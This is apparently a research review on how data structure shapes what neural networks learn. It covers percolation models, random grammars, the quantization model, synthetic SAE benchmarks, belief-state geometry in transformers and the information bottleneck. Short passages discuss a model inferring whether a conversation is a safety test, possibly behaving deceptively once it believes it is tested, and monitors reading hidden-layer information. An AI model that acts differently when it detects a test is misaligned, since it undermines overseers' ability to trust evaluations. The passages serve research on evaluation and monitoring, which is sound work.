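For d = 10, z is 20 and the threshold is 1/19, or about 5.3%. The average size of the cluster around a filled site is p_c(1 + p)/(p_c − p). This is 4.3 sites at p = 4%, 21 at 5% and 88 at 5.2%, and it becomes infinite at the threshold. Above the threshold, one cluster spans the whole lattice, and its share of the sites is an order parameter, like the average spin of the magnet.

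Near the threshold, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−τ)·e^(−cs), where c is proportional to (p_c − p)². Under this law, the average cluster size grows as (p_c − p)^(−2(3 − τ)). The exact formula above grows as (p_c − p)^(−1), so 2(3 − τ) = 1 and τ = 5/2. At the threshold, c is zero, which leaves the power law s^(−5/2). Clusters ten times larger are then 10^2.5, or about 316, times rarer. Large clusters still matter because the share of filled sites in clusters of at least s sites falls only as s^(−1/2). By this formula, 1% of filled sites belong to clusters of 10,000 or more sites.

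The clusters are also thin. Near the threshold, the typical path length inside a cluster grows as 1/(p_c − p) and the size s of the largest common clusters grows as 1/(p_c − p)², so path length grows as √s. A path through a high-dimensional lattice behaves like a random walk, which covers a distance proportional to the square root of its length. The radius of a cluster therefore grows as s^(1/4). Doubling the radius multiplies the number of sites by 16, whereas a solid ten-dimensional body would gain a factor of 1,024. The clusters thus have a fractal dimension of 4, as they do for any d of six or more.

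### From cluster sizes to scaling laws

Brill shows that an unlearned cluster adds to the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the best strategy is to learn the largest clusters first. At the threshold, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to 1/k², and the loss that remains after learning n clusters is proportional to 1/n. A model must also use capacity to fit the function within each cluster. On an object of dimension D, a ReLU network with N adjustable pieces leaves an error of about N^(−4/D), which is also 1/N when D = 4. So the loss should fall, at best, roughly as 1/N.

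The same reasoning predicts how the loss depends on the amount of data. A cluster of rank k contains a share of the examples proportional to 1/k², so a dataset of M examples covers clusters up to a rank of about √M, and the remaining loss is proportional to 1/√M.

Brill tested both laws on simulated clusters with 50 random seeds, and the results agreed with them. But the learner was a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, and Brill gave it each point's cluster and the distances along that cluster, which a neural network would have to learn.

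The comparison with language models is looser. The published fit to Chinchilla gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and a later reanalysis gave 0.35 and 0.37. Brill predicts 0.5 for data and either 1 or about 0.39 for parameters, depending on how many parameters one adjustable piece takes. Brill treats these values as limits that language models may not have reached, so lower measured exponents cannot count against the theory. An exponent above 0.5 for data would not clearly refute it either because, as Brill notes, careful selection of training data might exceed the limit.

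### Three kinds of feature

On data of this shape, a network has to work out which cluster an input belongs to and where in the cluster it lies. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) calls the features that identify the cluster context features, and those that give coordinates within it component features. A large cluster looks the same at every scale, so it contains subclusters within subclusters, and context features should form a matching hierarchy. A third kind, surface features, exists only because the second assumption is never quite true. For example, a language model can gain a little accuracy from memorised word associations that have no deeper basis. Brill also puts modular arithmetic in this category, because its structure comes from logic and not from facts about the world.

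The expected mix of label and coordinate features depends on p. Below the threshold there are many clusters, and each needs a label and its own coordinates. Just above the threshold, one thin cluster holds most of the data, so a few features of each kind should be enough. Far above it, that cluster fills all d dimensions evenly and has no subclusters to label, but it takes many coordinates to describe.

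| Filling probability | Context features | Component features |
|---|---|---|
| at or below the threshold | many | many |
| just above the threshold | few | few |
| far above the threshold | none | many |

Some findings from language models fit this picture. Brill cites neurons that respond to French text, to code in the Go language and to US patent documents, and these neurons look like context features. Larger SAEs tend to split features, which would make sense if the clusters are nested. Two-dimensional representations of weekdays and months are evidence for component features with several dimensions, but they fit only partly, because researchers found circles, while Brill's clusters are branching trees that should take about four dimensions to map.

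These matches are all qualitative and do not establish the value of p for text or any other natural data, which determines which row of the table applies. Brill argues indirectly that p should be near the threshold. Brill's reasoning is that data far below the threshold are close to noise, so there is little to learn, while learning from data far above it is hopelessly slow because the scaling exponent shrinks as 1/d, and people therefore collect datasets near the threshold. This is plausible, but any theory of data could include the claim that people choose learnable tasks.

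If this picture is right, the features form a tree that gains finer branches as models and datasets grow, so no list of them is ever complete. An auditor could only claim to have checked a model's concepts down to a certain level of detail. Brill also expects sparse dictionary methods such as SAEs to be useful mainly below the threshold, where most features are inactive on any one input.

### A dataset with a known hierarchy

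Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, turned this theory into datasets on which researchers can test their tools. They fix p at the threshold and add an explicit hierarchy of latent variables, hidden quantities that determine the right answer. Start with every site separate, each with its own latent. Then switch on the bonds within the clusters in random order. Each bond merges two groups of sites, and the merged group receives a new latent that sits above the latents of both parts. The target for a site is the normalised sum of the latents above it, from the top of its tree (z₀) down to its own (z_k):

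y = (z₀ + z₁ + … + z_k) / √(k + 1)

Suppose a cluster has three sites, A, B and C, and A and B merge first. A and B then share a latent q, and all three share a latent r. The target for A is (r + q + a)/√3 and the target for C is (r + c)/√2, where a and c are the sites' own latents. All latents are random numbers from a normal distribution.

Simulating a 100-dimensional lattice directly is impossible, so Brill and Carlson build a random tree instead, which has the same distribution as a cluster at the threshold. The mathematician Jim Pitman proved that one can build such a tree by merging smaller trees with probability proportional to their combined size. Brill and Carlson's algorithm, the cyclic coalescent, arranges n points in a ring in random order, each as its own block. In each round, it picks a point at random, picks a second point at random from the next block along the ring, joins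 the two points, merges their blocks and records a new latent. After n − 1 rounds, it has produced both the cluster and its hierarchy, in time almost proportional to n.

The ring gives the right probabilities because a random point is more likely to fall in a larger block. With blocks of 3, 1 and 1 points, the large block merges with each small one 40% of the time, and the small ones merge with each other 20% of the time. These probabilities match the 4:4:2 ratio that Pitman's rule requires.

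Brill and Carlson made one dataset from a single cluster of 200,000 points and another from many clusters with 2 million points, dropping clusters of fewer than 500 points from the second. They trained networks with three blocks of layers to predict the targets. The networks explained 94% of the variance on the single cluster and 88% on the many clusters, compared with 51% and 39% for linear regression. Copying the target of the nearest data point explained 94% and 86%.

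They then trained linear probes to read the latents from the network's activations, with a separate probe for every fifth level of the hierarchy down to level 200. As a control, they trained the same probes on the raw inputs. The probes had consistently lower error on the activations, but the advantage shrank for latents that covered more of the data, perhaps because a large group of points is already visible in the raw input.

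The network makes the hierarchy easier to read than it was in the input, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. If nearest-neighbour copying does as well, a network can do the task without computing the latents one level at a time. The probes also gave much the same errors in every block, which Brill and Carlson take as a sign that the network does not build up the sum layer by layer. A point in the single cluster has about 560 latents above it on average, so the probes covered only the upper part of the tree.

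Brill and Carlson call the probing a proof of concept and say that testing any specific claim would require intervening on the activations. They also note that their datasets contain only vectors with numerical targets, with no text or categories, and that the inputs have no parts that combine into wholes. They leave for future work whether SAEs trained on such a network would show the faults that SAEs show on language models.

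### Data built from parts

Brill and Carlson distinguish two kinds of hierarchy. Theirs is taxonomic, like the relation of spaniels to dogs. Real data also have a compositional hierarchy, in which letters make up words and words make up sentences. The best-studied model of compositional hierarchy is the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced.

It is a randomly chosen grammar. Each class label can produce any of m different strings of s high-level symbols. Each of these symbols can produce any of m strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels, so an input has s^L symbols. The strings that one symbol can produce are synonyms, and each string has only one possible parent. With 8 classes, s = 2, m = 8, L = 3 and 8 symbols at each level, the grammar generates 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) inputs of eight symbols each.

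Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with a single hidden layer needed to train on a fixed share of all possible inputs. Networks deeper than the grammar needed only about n·m^L examples, where n is the number of classes. That comes to 4,096 in the example.

The proposed explanation is that the networks identify synonyms by how often they occur in each class. A low-level string occurs slightly more often in some classes than in others, and its synonyms follow the same pattern. With v symbols at each level, the relative size of these differences is about √(mv/m^L). With P training examples, the random error in measuring them is about √(nmv/P). The two are equal at P = n·m^L, the number found in the experiments.

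Two further experiments support the explanation. Once the training set reached the same critical size, swapping synonyms in the input no longer changed the activations from the second layer onward. When the researchers altered the grammar so that low-level strings carried no information about the class, even deep networks stayed near chance after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

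*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) makes the model less artificial by extending it to sentences of varying length and shape. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn such a grammar level by level from inputs and labels alone. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) compares language models trained on text from a hierarchical grammar with models trained on text that has only short-range word statistics. The first group developed several internal mechanisms familiar from ordinary language models, and the second developed none of them.

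The closest quantitative match with real text also comes from this line of work. A model can learn only the correlations strong enough to stand out from noise in its finite training set, and in text these are mostly short-range, so more data lets it use longer contexts. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. From these two rates alone, with no adjustable constants, they predicted how loss falls with the amount of data. The predictions matched GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models that they trained on the text datasets TinyStories and WikiText. This is a harder test than any applied to the percolation model, but it covers only scaling with data and provides little information about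 which features the models contain.

### Smooth surfaces and separate skills

Two older accounts correspond to the two sides of Brill's threshold. In one, the data lie near a smooth surface, or manifold, of low dimension D, and a larger network fits a function on that surface in finer pieces. The loss falls with network size N as N^(−4/D), so Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would imply a surface of about 12 dimensions.

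*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model acquires separate skills, called quanta, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a fact, and that it has either learned each one or not. If the k-th most useful skill helps on a fraction of samples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss remaining after the model learns the n most useful skills is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the number of training examples.

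Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks to show that this can happen. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, and mostly learned the more common ones first, but the average loss fell smoothly.

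The evidence from language is rougher. In the Pythia models, loss fell with parameter count with an exponent of 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall with rank at a slope of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues looked for the skills by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouping those that would push the model's weights in similar directions. The group sizes had a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Predictions for most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of at one, so either each token depends on many skills or the skills are not discrete.

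The model can also be tested on how it links the two exponents. For the reanalysed Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.35, it predicts a data exponent of 0.26, well below the measured 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds a similar shortfall for training time and proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The Domino model predicts equal exponents for parameters and training time, which seems closer to published results.

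### What would tell the models apart

Brill's theory and Michaud's can be compared directly, because the percolation threshold fixes α at 1. Cluster sizes should then fall with rank at a slope of −2. The slope measured on Pythia was −1.24, which differs from −2 by much more than the stated uncertainty. If that measurement is right, text is not exactly at the threshold, though it could be below it, where the largest clusters are missing and the top of the ranking is flatter. But the grouping method was crude, and the model had only 19 million parameters outside its token tables. Repeating the measurement on a larger model with a better method would be a good test of the percolation picture.

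Whether a network learns separate skills or fits a smooth surface affects how its performance on a single token improves with scale. To test this, Michaud and colleagues suggest training each model size several times from different random starts. If average performance over these runs still jumps at a certain size, the skill is discrete. If it improves gradually, the jumps in single runs were noise. The activations within one narrow context would also help distinguish the two accounts. If Brill is right, they should branch and have a dimension of about 4, while on the manifold account they should be smooth and probably have a higher dimension.

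The natural test for grammars is to swap interchangeable phrases and see whether activations in the deeper layers change. The percolation model makes no prediction about this test because its inputs have no parts to swap. More than one of these accounts may be true, since text has both topics and syntax.

The order in which models learn skills matters most for safety. If frequency alone decides that order, developers could forecast a dangerous ability from how often it would help to predict the training text. For example, a skill that helps on one sample in a billion and takes a thousand relevant samples to learn should appear after about a trillion samples. But Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may depend on one another, in which case a skill could appear earlier or later than forecast. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that broad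 training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Researchers could test whether frequency alone decides the order by training a model on two equally frequent skills, only one of which builds on a third.

### Checking tools against known features

A model of text can be useful for testing interpretability tools even if it is wrong, as long as its true features are known. With synthetic data from such a model, researchers can count both the features a sparse autoencoder finds and the ones it misses. In a language model, they can count only the features it finds, and one it misses might be dangerous.

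*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from known features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, uses 16,384 features from the benchmark, with hierarchies three levels deep. SAEs trained on such data reproduced several faults seen in language models, including good reconstruction without good features. The benchmark also exposed a new fault in a more elaborate type, the matching pursuit SAE, which reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the interference between features, without learning the features themselves. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, the better reconstruction would have looked like an improvement.

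Other synthetic tests isolate one difficulty at a time. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes an experiment on a small tree of known features, in which a child feature could be active only when its parent was. Standard SAEs merged the parent into its children, while SAEs with nested dictionaries did so less. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. SAEs captured the space around a shape best at intermediate sparsity. Even when a single SAE setting had missed a shape, the researchers could often recover it afterwards.

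SynthSAEBench generates synthetic activations without a network, so its list of features is exactly what a tool should find. With synthetic inputs, such as percolation data or strings from a grammar, researchers know the features of the data, but the network may have solved the task another way. If a tool then fails to find a feature, either the tool missed it or the network never represented it. Intervening on the activations can help to distinguish these cases. A tool that fails on synthetic activations has a fault that developers should fix before relying on it for a real model. A pass is weaker evidence, because a real model's features may have a structure that the test lacks.

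## Do networks represent the process that generated their data?

The next word in a text often depends on facts the text never states, such as who is speaking or whether a story is about to end. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, deals with this kind of problem. Physicists in the field work out what an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future.

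Two pasts of a process belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, since telling them apart wouldn't improve predictions. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) calls these groups causal states. The states and the rules for moving between them form the ε-machine of the process. A fair coin has one causal state, because no past helps to predict the next toss. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes causal states as minimal sufficient statistics, which means that they keep only the information useful for prediction, and all of it.

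### How an ideal observer updates a belief

The usual model of such a process is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a machine with a few hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and either changes state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the symbols. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states given the symbols so far.

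Let T(x)ᵢⱼ be the probability that a machine in state i emits symbol x and moves to state j. Bayes' rule then turns the old belief η, written as a row of probabilities, into the new belief

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B; otherwise it emits a 0. An observer who starts from even odds and sees a 1 raises the probability of A to 0.8. The machine may then switch, so the probability of A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second 1 raises it to 0.92, and the possible switch lowers it to about 0.84. However many 1s follow, the next-step probability levels off at about 0.87, because the machine may always have just switched. The order of the symbols also matters, since the next-step probability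 of A is 0.57 after a 0 and then a 1, but 0.43 after a 1 and then a 0.

The set of beliefs an observer can reach may be a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale. If the persistence in the example is lowered from 0.9 to 0.7, the long-run probability of A is between 0.57 and 0.65 when the latest symbol was a 1, and between 0.35 and 0.43 when it was a 0. No history gives a value between these ranges. The symbol before the latest one splits each range again. After a final 1, the probability is between 0.57 and 0.60 if the previous symbol was a 0, and between 0.64 and 0.65 if it was a 1. Each earlier symbol creates further gaps, so the whole history can be recovered from the exact probability. At a persistence of 0.9, the ranges overlap and the gaps close. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the same splitting can produce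 intricate two-dimensional patterns.

### The fractal inside a transformer

In next-token prediction, a network is trained only on tokens, not on the hidden states of the process that generated them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether beliefs about these states still appear in the activations. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with four layers and 64 activations at each position in the text.

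Shai and colleagues' main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and has a favoured symbol that it emits 85% of the time. After training the network, they computed the ideal belief b for every possible input, recorded the final layer's activations a, and fitted a linear probe, b ≈ Wa + c. The probe's output reproduced the predicted fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so a typical point was about 0.02 away from its correct place in the triangle.

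A probe that combines 64 activations might find a pattern that isn't there, so the experiment included several controls. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked almost as well on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, and the fit improved as the loss fell.

In Mess3, an observer's beliefs about the hidden state are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two a network stores. The second process, Random-Random-XOR, separates them. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The first bit does not affect the probabilities for the second, but an observer must remember it to predict the third.

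An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between beliefs read from the network with the true distances and found an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains). Distances between next-symbol probabilities gave an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore held information about symbols after the next one, though it was trained only to predict the next one. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, which appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

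Theory does not guarantee this result for transformers. A recurrent network carries only a summary from one step to the next, so it must keep the whole belief in that summary to predict as well as possible. A transformer can go back to earlier tokens and recompute what it needs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. The evidence that trained transformers store beliefs linearly is empirical, and the finding might not hold for other data or other networks.

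### What attention can add up

Bayes' rule updates probabilities one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions at once. Its attention heads move information between positions by adding up contributions from earlier positions, using weights that cannot be negative. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the closest approximation to Bayes' rule that a head can compute. This approximation starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each past symbol, equal to the change that symbol would justify by itself.

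The two-state example shows how this goes wrong. At a persistence of 0.9, a single 1 raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.74, a correction of 0.24, and the correction shrinks by a fifth with each further step. After three 1s, the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.19 + 0.15 = 1.08, which is too large to be a probability. The correct value is 0.86. In the trained transformers, the activations just after attention formed a different fractal from the true one, close to what the formula predicts. The next layer, which acts on each position separately, then corrected its shape.

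Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted the attention weights. If each Mess3 state moves to each of the other two with probability x, a symbol n steps back should have a weight proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. At x = 0.15 the weight falls by 45% per step, and the trained network's weights followed this curve closely. When x is above 1/3, the base is negative, so a symbol's influence should change sign with every step. A single head can't do this, and networks with one head predicted worse. Networks with two heads learned to use one for the positive terms and the other for the negative.

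This is stronger evidence than a good probe, because the theory predicted how the network computes its beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. Even within Mess3, though, the formula matched less well when the favoured symbol appeared less than 20% or more than 60% of the time.

### Separate beliefs for separate things

Text depends on many hidden variables, and a joint belief about them quickly becomes too large to store. Five independent variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief needs 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only 2 dimensions each, or 10 in total, and lose no information as long as the variables remain independent given the observed tokens.

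In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes. They merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so the data did not label the separate outputs. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The beliefs about the five processes lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Networks with ample room for the joint belief gave similar results.

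The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which ties the variables together and makes separate beliefs about each variable less accurate than a joint belief about all of them. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions early in training. At higher noise levels, the activations later expanded slowly into more dimensions, and the networks' predictions improved. The 2026 paper presents this as evidence that transformers have a bias towards dividing the world into parts.

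*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that respond to each other. It proves that an observer who sees every action can keep a separate belief about each agent, provided the beliefs start out uncorrelated. For two agents with three hidden states and three actions each, this takes 10 dimensions instead of 26. Transformers trained on exchanges between such agents stored both beliefs, with an R² of at least 0.992. The separation can break down when the record of actions is coarse-grained, for instance by merging different actions into one symbol, so models trained on ordinary text may not have the same structure.

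The possible beliefs about a three-state variable fill a triangle, so they form another multi-dimensional feature. An SAE would split this feature among many dictionary entries, just as it splits a circle.

### What a model must track about its situation

If these results hold for large models, a developer could work out from the training data what a model must keep track of, before examining its activations. The 2024 paper applies this reasoning to users. If the training data contain different kinds of user, a good predictor has to infer the current user's kind from the conversation, and the theory should predict how quickly it adapts.

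The same reasoning applies to whether a conversation is a safety test. Suppose 1 in 100 conversations in the data is a test, and a new conversation contains ten independent cues, each twice as likely in a test as elsewhere. The odds of a test rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of 91%. An ideal predictor would track this probability if tests and ordinary conversations tend to continue differently. If they always continued the same way, prediction would not require a model to distinguish them. Developers could therefore remove differences in how they continue from the data, or check whether a model's activations represent this probability before trusting its test results.

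In an interview with Astera, Simplex's founders go further and argue that without an understanding of internal geometry, people are "largely blind to the system's intentions". But a belief state does not contain an intention. A model might behave honestly or deceptively given the same belief that it is being tested. The theory also covers only training on prediction, and later stages of training could change how a model uses its beliefs.

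### When a probe finds what the network does not use

A linear probe is weak evidence of what a network uses. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) draws on an old result that a linear map can recover almost any target from enough random nonlinear functions of the input. Shuffling the beliefs does not rule out this explanation, because a probe on random features would also fail to fit shuffled beliefs. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is more useful, because an untrained network computes random features. In the Mess3 experiment, the fit was worse early in training, so random features cannot explain all of the later fit.

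A better test still is to change the activations to match a different belief and check whether the predictions change accordingly. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) did this with the original Mess3 network. Ordinary probes read the beliefs accurately, but changing the activations along the directions they had found did not produce the right predictions. Ridge probes, which penalize large coefficients, did much better. This is probably because an ordinary probe can rely on directions in which the activations hardly vary, which may be enough to read a belief but not to change one. So the Mess3 network does use its beliefs, but the 2024 paper's method did not reliably locate them.

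Ehrlich and colleagues also intervened by replacing the belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the ideal ones for the new belief, but the method did not work for every process they tried.

### From toy processes to language models

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same geometry in six open language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 HMMs, with no further training, so each model had to infer the process from the sequence. Probes fitted to the last quarter of each sequence recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

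Those numbers are somewhat weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because probes for the same HMMs' beliefs still scored surprisingly well when Balcells and colleagues used letters with no long-range structure. The extra accuracy on true HMM sequences is better evidence, and it was larger for the processes where theory predicts a larger difference. The models' own predictions were good but far from ideal. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

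Inserting a new belief at the last ten positions moved the models' predictions towards those the belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. But a belief includes next-letter probabilities, and Balcells and colleagues accept that these alone could explain the effect. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports similar successful interventions, but in the small model OLMo-2-1B, replacing the activations had no effect on the predictions, even though a probe could read the beliefs well.

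All of these models had learned from ordinary text, but the researchers tested them on artificial sequences. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which found that a language model's beliefs can lie on curved surfaces, is also limited to numerical data. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to natural language by putting a hidden variable in ordinary-looking documents. A language model wrote the documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE directions, arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours.

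Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on this text. A probe recovered the ideal belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the fit therefore came from identifying the current direction, and only about 0.08 from information about how directions follow one another. A test of how the directions were arranged gave a clearer result. Of the 2,520 possible ways to place the eight directions on a ring, the true order fitted the new model's activations best, but it ranked in the middle for the control.

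The hardest test is to look for beliefs in natural text without planting anything. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE entries whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. Five of the 13 candidates passed the main test: position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single entry did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed. Only one of the five also stood out when used to steer the model's writing, scoring 0.42 against at most 0.36 for the random groups. It seemed to track grammatical person, but one of its three corners had no reliable meaning. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and three random groups are too few for a firm comparison.

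Levinson had no correct answer to compare with, because nobody knows the process that generates natural text. With unlimited hidden states, some HMM can generate any dataset, so no evidence can refute the claim that a model tracks the hidden states of English until someone specifies those states. Causal states would in principle provide that specification, but nobody can compute them for English.

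Size is also a problem, because even a realistic board game would require beliefs with more dimensions than a transformer has, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper. Separate beliefs require fewer dimensions, but a large model must still discard something, and the theory of the ideal observer does not determine what. A model might drop the belief that it is being tested if that belief rarely improves its predictions. Researchers could test this with Jerpelea's method by planting a variable such as "this conversation is monitored" in training text, reducing its influence on the words step by step, and recording the point at which the belief disappears from the activations.

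## What information does a network keep, and would another network keep the same?

No network has room for everything an ideal observer would know, so training must favour some information over the rest. In 2000 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed a rule for making such choices, the information bottleneck: keep what helps to predict the target and discard everything else. Let X be the input, Y the target and Z the representation, for instance one layer's activations. The best representation minimises

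I(X; Z) − β·I(Y; Z)

where I is mutual information and β says how many bits about the input one bit about the target is worth.

Suppose the input is two independent fair bits and the target equals the first bit. The objective to be minimized is 2 − β if the representation keeps both bits, 1 − β if it keeps only the first, and 0 if it keeps nothing. Keeping only the first bit is therefore best when β is above 1, and keeping nothing is best when β is below 1. When the input X is the past of a process and the target Y is its future, the best representation becomes the causal states of computational mechanics as β grows without limit.

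### The dispute over compression

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that ordinary training comes close to solving this problem. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks train in two phases, first a short fitting phase in which I(Y; Z) rises while the loss falls, then a much longer compression phase in which I(X; Z) falls. They argued that compression helps the network generalise. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) calls the second phase surprising, because the loss contains no term that rewards compression.

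Andrew Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that the second phase came from the type of neuron and the method of measurement. An ordinary network adds no noise, so different inputs nearly always produce different activations, and the exact value of I(X; Z) hardly changes. Researchers therefore sort the activations into bins before calculating it, and the result depends on how the bins are chosen.

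Suppose a neuron outputs tanh(wx), where x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the output is sorted into bins of width 0.1. At w = 1, the binned output carries 4.0 bits of information about x. At w = 100, it carries only 1.2 bits because nearly every output is close to 1 or −1, although the exact output still determines x. For a ReLU neuron, the same increase in w raises the information from 2.4 to 6.0 bits, because the outputs spread over more bins. Saxe and colleagues saw such a drop, called compression, with neurons whose output levels off, such as tanh, but not with ReLU. They also showed that deep linear networks can generalise without compression.

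The exchange became heated, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes one response that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists later studies that did find compression with ReLU, and in larger networks trained on ImageNet. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites Gabrié and colleagues, who found compression with ReLU when the input contained information irrelevant to the task. But *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a review by Geiger, who thought compression was more likely to be absent, and work by Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, who saw compression consistently only in the output layer.

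Most of this evidence is compatible with the view that there is no universal compression phase and that networks don't need one to generalise. In some networks, the activations for similar inputs move closer together during training, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) reports that the measured fall in information amounts to this geometric clustering.

The newest evidence in favour comes from language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) followed the open model OLMo2 7B through its first stage of training. Information about the following text rose first, and information about the input then fell slowly. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed poorly. To avoid some of the problems with binning, the study rescaled every activation vector to length 1 and measured how the vectors spread over randomly chosen directions, but this is still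 a softened form of binning. In most of the results, the "input" is a single token, so a fall in information about it means that the activations depend less on that token. This reveals little about whether the model has forgotten a fact from earlier in the text.

Conklin and colleagues also found that the ratio I(Y; Z)/I(X; Z) correlates with scores on six benchmarks across six model families. The ratio would be 1 for a perfectly economical representation, but it is the same whether the representation shares 0.1 bits or 3 bits with both the input and the target.

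*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that training need not reach an optimal bottleneck and that late layers still contain very rich information. An auditor therefore can't assume that compression has left only what the answer requires in those layers. For example, a model that has inferred a user's medical condition may carry that inference to its last layers even when the answer doesn't depend on it. The extra information also helps a monitor, which can sometimes read things that never appear in the output.

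### The shortest description

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model gives the shortest total message, which consists of a description of the model followed by a description of the data using that model. Suppose 900 of 1,000 coin tosses come up heads. A plain list of the results takes 1,000 bits. Stating the coin's bias to a sensible precision takes about 5 bits, and an efficient code for a coin with that bias then needs 469 bits for the tosses, for a total of about 474. The length of the second part is the loss in different units, since an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p.

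In 1993 Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the minimum description length principle to networks by adding noise to the weights during training. A weight that tolerates more noise needs fewer digits, and their method balanced the digits saved against the extra error. (The local learning coefficient measures a related tolerance to changes in the weights.) The same calculation can show whether to compress a finished network. Cutting a billion weights from 16 bits each to 4 saves 12 billion bits. If this raises the loss by 0.01 nats per token over a trillion tokens, describing the text takes 14.4 billion more bits, so the total description gets longer. If the loss rises by only 0.005, the text takes 7.2 billion more bits, and the total gets shorter.

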